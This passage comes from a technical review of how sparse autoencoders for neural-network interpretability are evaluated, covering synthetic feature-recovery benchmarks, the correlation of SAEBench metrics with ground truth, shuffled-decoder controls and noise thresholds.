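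The forum post *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* reports that dictionaries for the trained networks scored much higher on coverage than those for a network with random weights. Automated interpretability scores often fail to show this difference. But some of the Othello network's own neurons also scored quite well on coverage, so a good score doesn't always require a sparse autoencoder.

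In these experiments, the researchers know the facts about the board but not the directions the network uses to represent them. The network may also use features that nobody listed, such as a common arrangement of several pieces. To allow for such combinations, Zhang (2026) fitted decision trees that predict from a set of board facts when each latent fires, using a network trained on 6×6 Othello. In the first layer, the trees predicted 58.1% of the latents with an F1 above 0.99. To check directions as well as firing, researchers have to build the activations themselves.

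### Good reconstruction from a few common features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also introduced the frozen baselines, describes a synthetic experiment with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features per input. The team trained four designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

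When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's better recovery is surprising because the number of features present in each input varied, typically between 11 and 29, and BatchTopK can adapt to such variation while TopK can't. The team suggests that TopK's strict limit of 20 latents per input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

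In a more realistic version, some features appeared in 6% of inputs and others in only three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Reconstruction can look good when most features are missing because some features fire much more often than others. In this data, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Learning a rare feature therefore improves the average reconstruction very little, even if it is the feature a researcher wants to find.

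A perfect dictionary and an untrained random one would both have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.35, so measuring direction spread would not reveal the problem either.

The experiment is a very hard test, though. If 20 features of equal strength are active in 100 dimensions, the dot product between the input and an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45 of a feature's strength. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then look at least as strong as a typical active one. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that recovery is still possible, but the other designs' failure may be weak evidence of how they would perform on less crowded activations.

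### SynthSAEBench: correlation, hierarchy and superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to be closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on an average input. By the same calculation, fewer than one inactive feature per input would look as strong as a typical active one.

To generate each activation, the program first draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds give the features rates from 40% down to 0.05%. The program then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top and three levels below it, with each feature branching into four more specific ones at the next level. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of the four can be active at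 a time. Finally, the program gives each active feature a strength and adds up the features' directions, scaled by those strengths.

The features overlap because they far outnumber the dimensions. A feature's largest absolute cosine with another feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a network the size of Gemma-2-2B would have similar overlap if it represented a billion features. They recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because a dictionary for a real language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

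The comparison covered five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between these two and performed almost equally. Increasing the correlations between features generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, which is expected if autoencoders mix features that occur together.

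The best Matryoshka autoencoders reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was in the activations. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision.

The best design also depends on the data and the score. When feature strengths varied widely, the original ReLU design had the best MCC of the five designs, although F1 fell for all of them. Researchers who want accurate directions might therefore choose a different autoencoder than researchers who want accurate detectors.

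*Sanity Checks* also used this benchmark and got a different ranking. At an L0 of 100, TopK matched the true features best, with an average maximum cosine of 0.825, followed by JumpReLU (0.499), BatchTopK (0.489) and Matryoshka (0.375). Matryoshka's last place contradicts the original comparison, but TopK's lead does not, because that comparison did not include TopK.

Differences in set-up probably explain some of this. If the team had averaged over all 16,384 true features, 4,096 perfect latents would have scored only about 0.35, because the other features would match only by chance. So TopK's 0.825 must come from a larger dictionary or a different average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed how Matryoshka revives dead latents, which improved its results, especially at low L0. Matryoshka's advantage may depend on these choices.

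*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) keeps the two-part test, scoring a new method on both directions and firing. However, one of its experiments uses as many latents as true features and removes the rule that ties a specific feature's strength to its parent's, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the original benchmark.

### Do better dictionaries get better scores?

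Chanin, who worked on both benchmarks, used SynthSAEBench to check the measures in SAEBench. A good measure should give higher scores to dictionaries that are closer to the true features. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries, one for each of the same five designs at each of seven L0 values, and added a perfect one with the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features. Other controls had random weights or a shuffled decoder.

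The synthetic tests imitate the real ones. In a probing task, the goal might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. The tasks that combine features account for human concepts that cover several of them. For example, "the letter L" might cover separate features for the capital and lower-case forms. Chanin could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

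The table gives each measure's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained dictionaries. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the two removal tests set 10, 100 or 500 latents to zero.

| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
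| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. It also passed a negative check, because its one-latent scores for features outside the 4,096 most common had almost no correlation with MCC. But it can't distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. With 16 latents, probes on almost every trained dictionary identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though those dictionaries' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

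Sparse probing also correlated less with F1 than with MCC. With 16 latents and single features, its correlation with F1 was −0.22. The probe learns its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often can still be useful for probing, whereas every false positive lowers F1. A high probing score means that a concept is easy to read from a few latents, but those latents may also fire for other concepts.

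Scores on spurious correlation removal correlated reasonably well with MCC when ten latents were removed, but the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 were removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse. The correlation at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed the features' frequencies or strengths, although each variation used only five trained dictionaries.

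Targeted probe perturbation was no better. With ten latents, it did not correlate with MCC for the common features but had a correlation of 0.42 for the rare ones, which the dictionaries were not expected to represent. Its correlation with F1 on the common features was −0.69. Chanin suggests that the metric may partly measure how features mix.

Chanin did not calculate direction spread, but it would again fail to distinguish the perfect dictionary from the random ones, because both should have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.13.

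### The right directions on the wrong latents

In an even clearer test, Chanin randomly shuffled a trained dictionary's decoder directions among its latents. A latent that fires for French text might then write the direction for baseball. The encoder still works and the dictionary still contains every learned direction, but the directions no longer match the latents.

Chanin applied this control to a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents, as well as to the synthetic one. The comparison also included random weights with the same L0. These are averages over three runs:

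| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Larger probing suite, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

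Probing and interpretability, which use only the encoder, did not detect the damage, while the other three scores fell sharply. The RAVEL score fell below the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing, probably because the wrong directions disrupted attributes that should have stayed the same. The fall in targeted probe perturbation is less convincing than it looks, because the score for the intact dictionary had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

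Shuffling leaves the set of decoder directions the same, so, like a rotation, it changes neither nearest-neighbour similarity nor mean pairwise similarity. This is an inference from the formula for spread, not one of Chanin's findings. A researcher could report wide spread, high interpretability and good sparse probing for a dictionary in which almost every latent has the wrong decoder direction.

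If the decoder directions were shuffled among the latents, MCC would not change, because it compares the learned directions with the true ones regardless of the latents' order. F1 as SynthSAEBench defines it would fall sharply, because it uses each latent's decoder direction to decide which feature the latent should detect. Tests with known features therefore need to check each latent's direction and firing together.

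Ordinary training would not produce a shuffled decoder, because its reconstruction would be terrible. The control tests what a measure can detect, not how often dictionaries fail this way. Milder mismatches occur, such as latents that have the right direction but rarely fire for their feature. To detect them, a researcher needs at least one measure that uses the encoder and decoder together, and reconstruction is the simplest.

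### How large a difference is reliable?

Even a valid measure can be too noisy to separate similar dictionaries. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,536 latents five times, changing only the random seed used for scoring. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, the smallest reliable difference between two dictionaries that have each been scored once is

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

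The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the 95% threshold when five runs provide the estimate of $s$.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Larger probing suite, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
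| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The larger probing suite uses 113 datasets instead of five and sets the strength of its classifiers' penalty by cross-validation. Chanin considers it the most reliable measure in the audit. It separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka autoencoders well throughout training.

These thresholds weaken part of the case for OrtSAE. At layer 20 of Gemma, its score on spurious correlation removal was 0.014 higher than BatchTopK's, which is less than half the threshold if the test removed ten latents. The gain of 0.048 on Llama would pass that threshold, but not the threshold of 0.086 for 500 latents. The thresholds are rough because noise also varies between dictionaries.

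The thresholds don't account for the variation from retraining a dictionary. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On nine measures, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. With four variants, this could easily happen by chance, so a single run is weak evidence that a small design change helps.

### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

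Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced SAEBench, found that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of its eight measures at the usual L0 values: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Matryoshka did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered, and its lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

Chanin's advice to abandon spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation doesn't reverse the result, but it leaves fewer independent reasons to believe it. The SAEBench comparison mostly used 20 latents for these two tests. With up to 20 latents, spurious correlation removal still correlated positively with MCC in the main synthetic test, so its result may be somewhat informative, but the result for targeted probe perturbation is harder to defend.

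Among the remaining measures, RAVEL is precise and detects a shuffled decoder, but nobody can check it against synthetic features. Sparse probing tracks MCC, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores differed little between designs. Several groups have found that Matryoshka does better on absorption, the measure where its advantage is largest. Chanin left absorption out because it diagnoses one particular failure rather than measuring overall quality, so its reliability is still unknown.

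The original SynthSAEBench comparison is important support for Matryoshka because it uses true features and doesn't depend on any of these measures. But two-thirds of its features belong to a hierarchy in which general features are more common than specific ones, the structure Matryoshka was designed for. In the *Sanity Checks* data, which had no hierarchy, Matryoshka recovered about as few features as BatchTopK. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK is believable if language models have similar hierarchies, but its size is uncertain.

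Neither synthetic comparison included OrtSAE, so they can't show whether its wider spread helps it recover more true features than Matryoshka or BatchTopK.

### What the synthetic data assume

Both synthetic tests assume that every feature is a single direction whose strength can vary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not hold for all concepts in a language model. They also can't know how many features a real model has, or how strongly those features are correlated. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails under such favourable assumptions is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

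The random directions matter even more for judging spread. In SynthSAEBench, a specific feature is almost perpendicular to its parent and to the other features under that parent. No features form a circle like the days of the week, and related features don't cluster. A dictionary for this data should have widely spread directions because the researchers placed the features that way. A method that pushes directions apart could do well here even if it would damage a dictionary for a real network.

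SynthSAEBench lets researchers change any part of the data, so they could test this risk. They could give related features a cosine of 0.5, train BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE dictionaries, and compare their MCC and F1 scores with those obtained when the features have random directions. If OrtSAE's scores fell much more than the others', its penalty would be separating features that belong close together.
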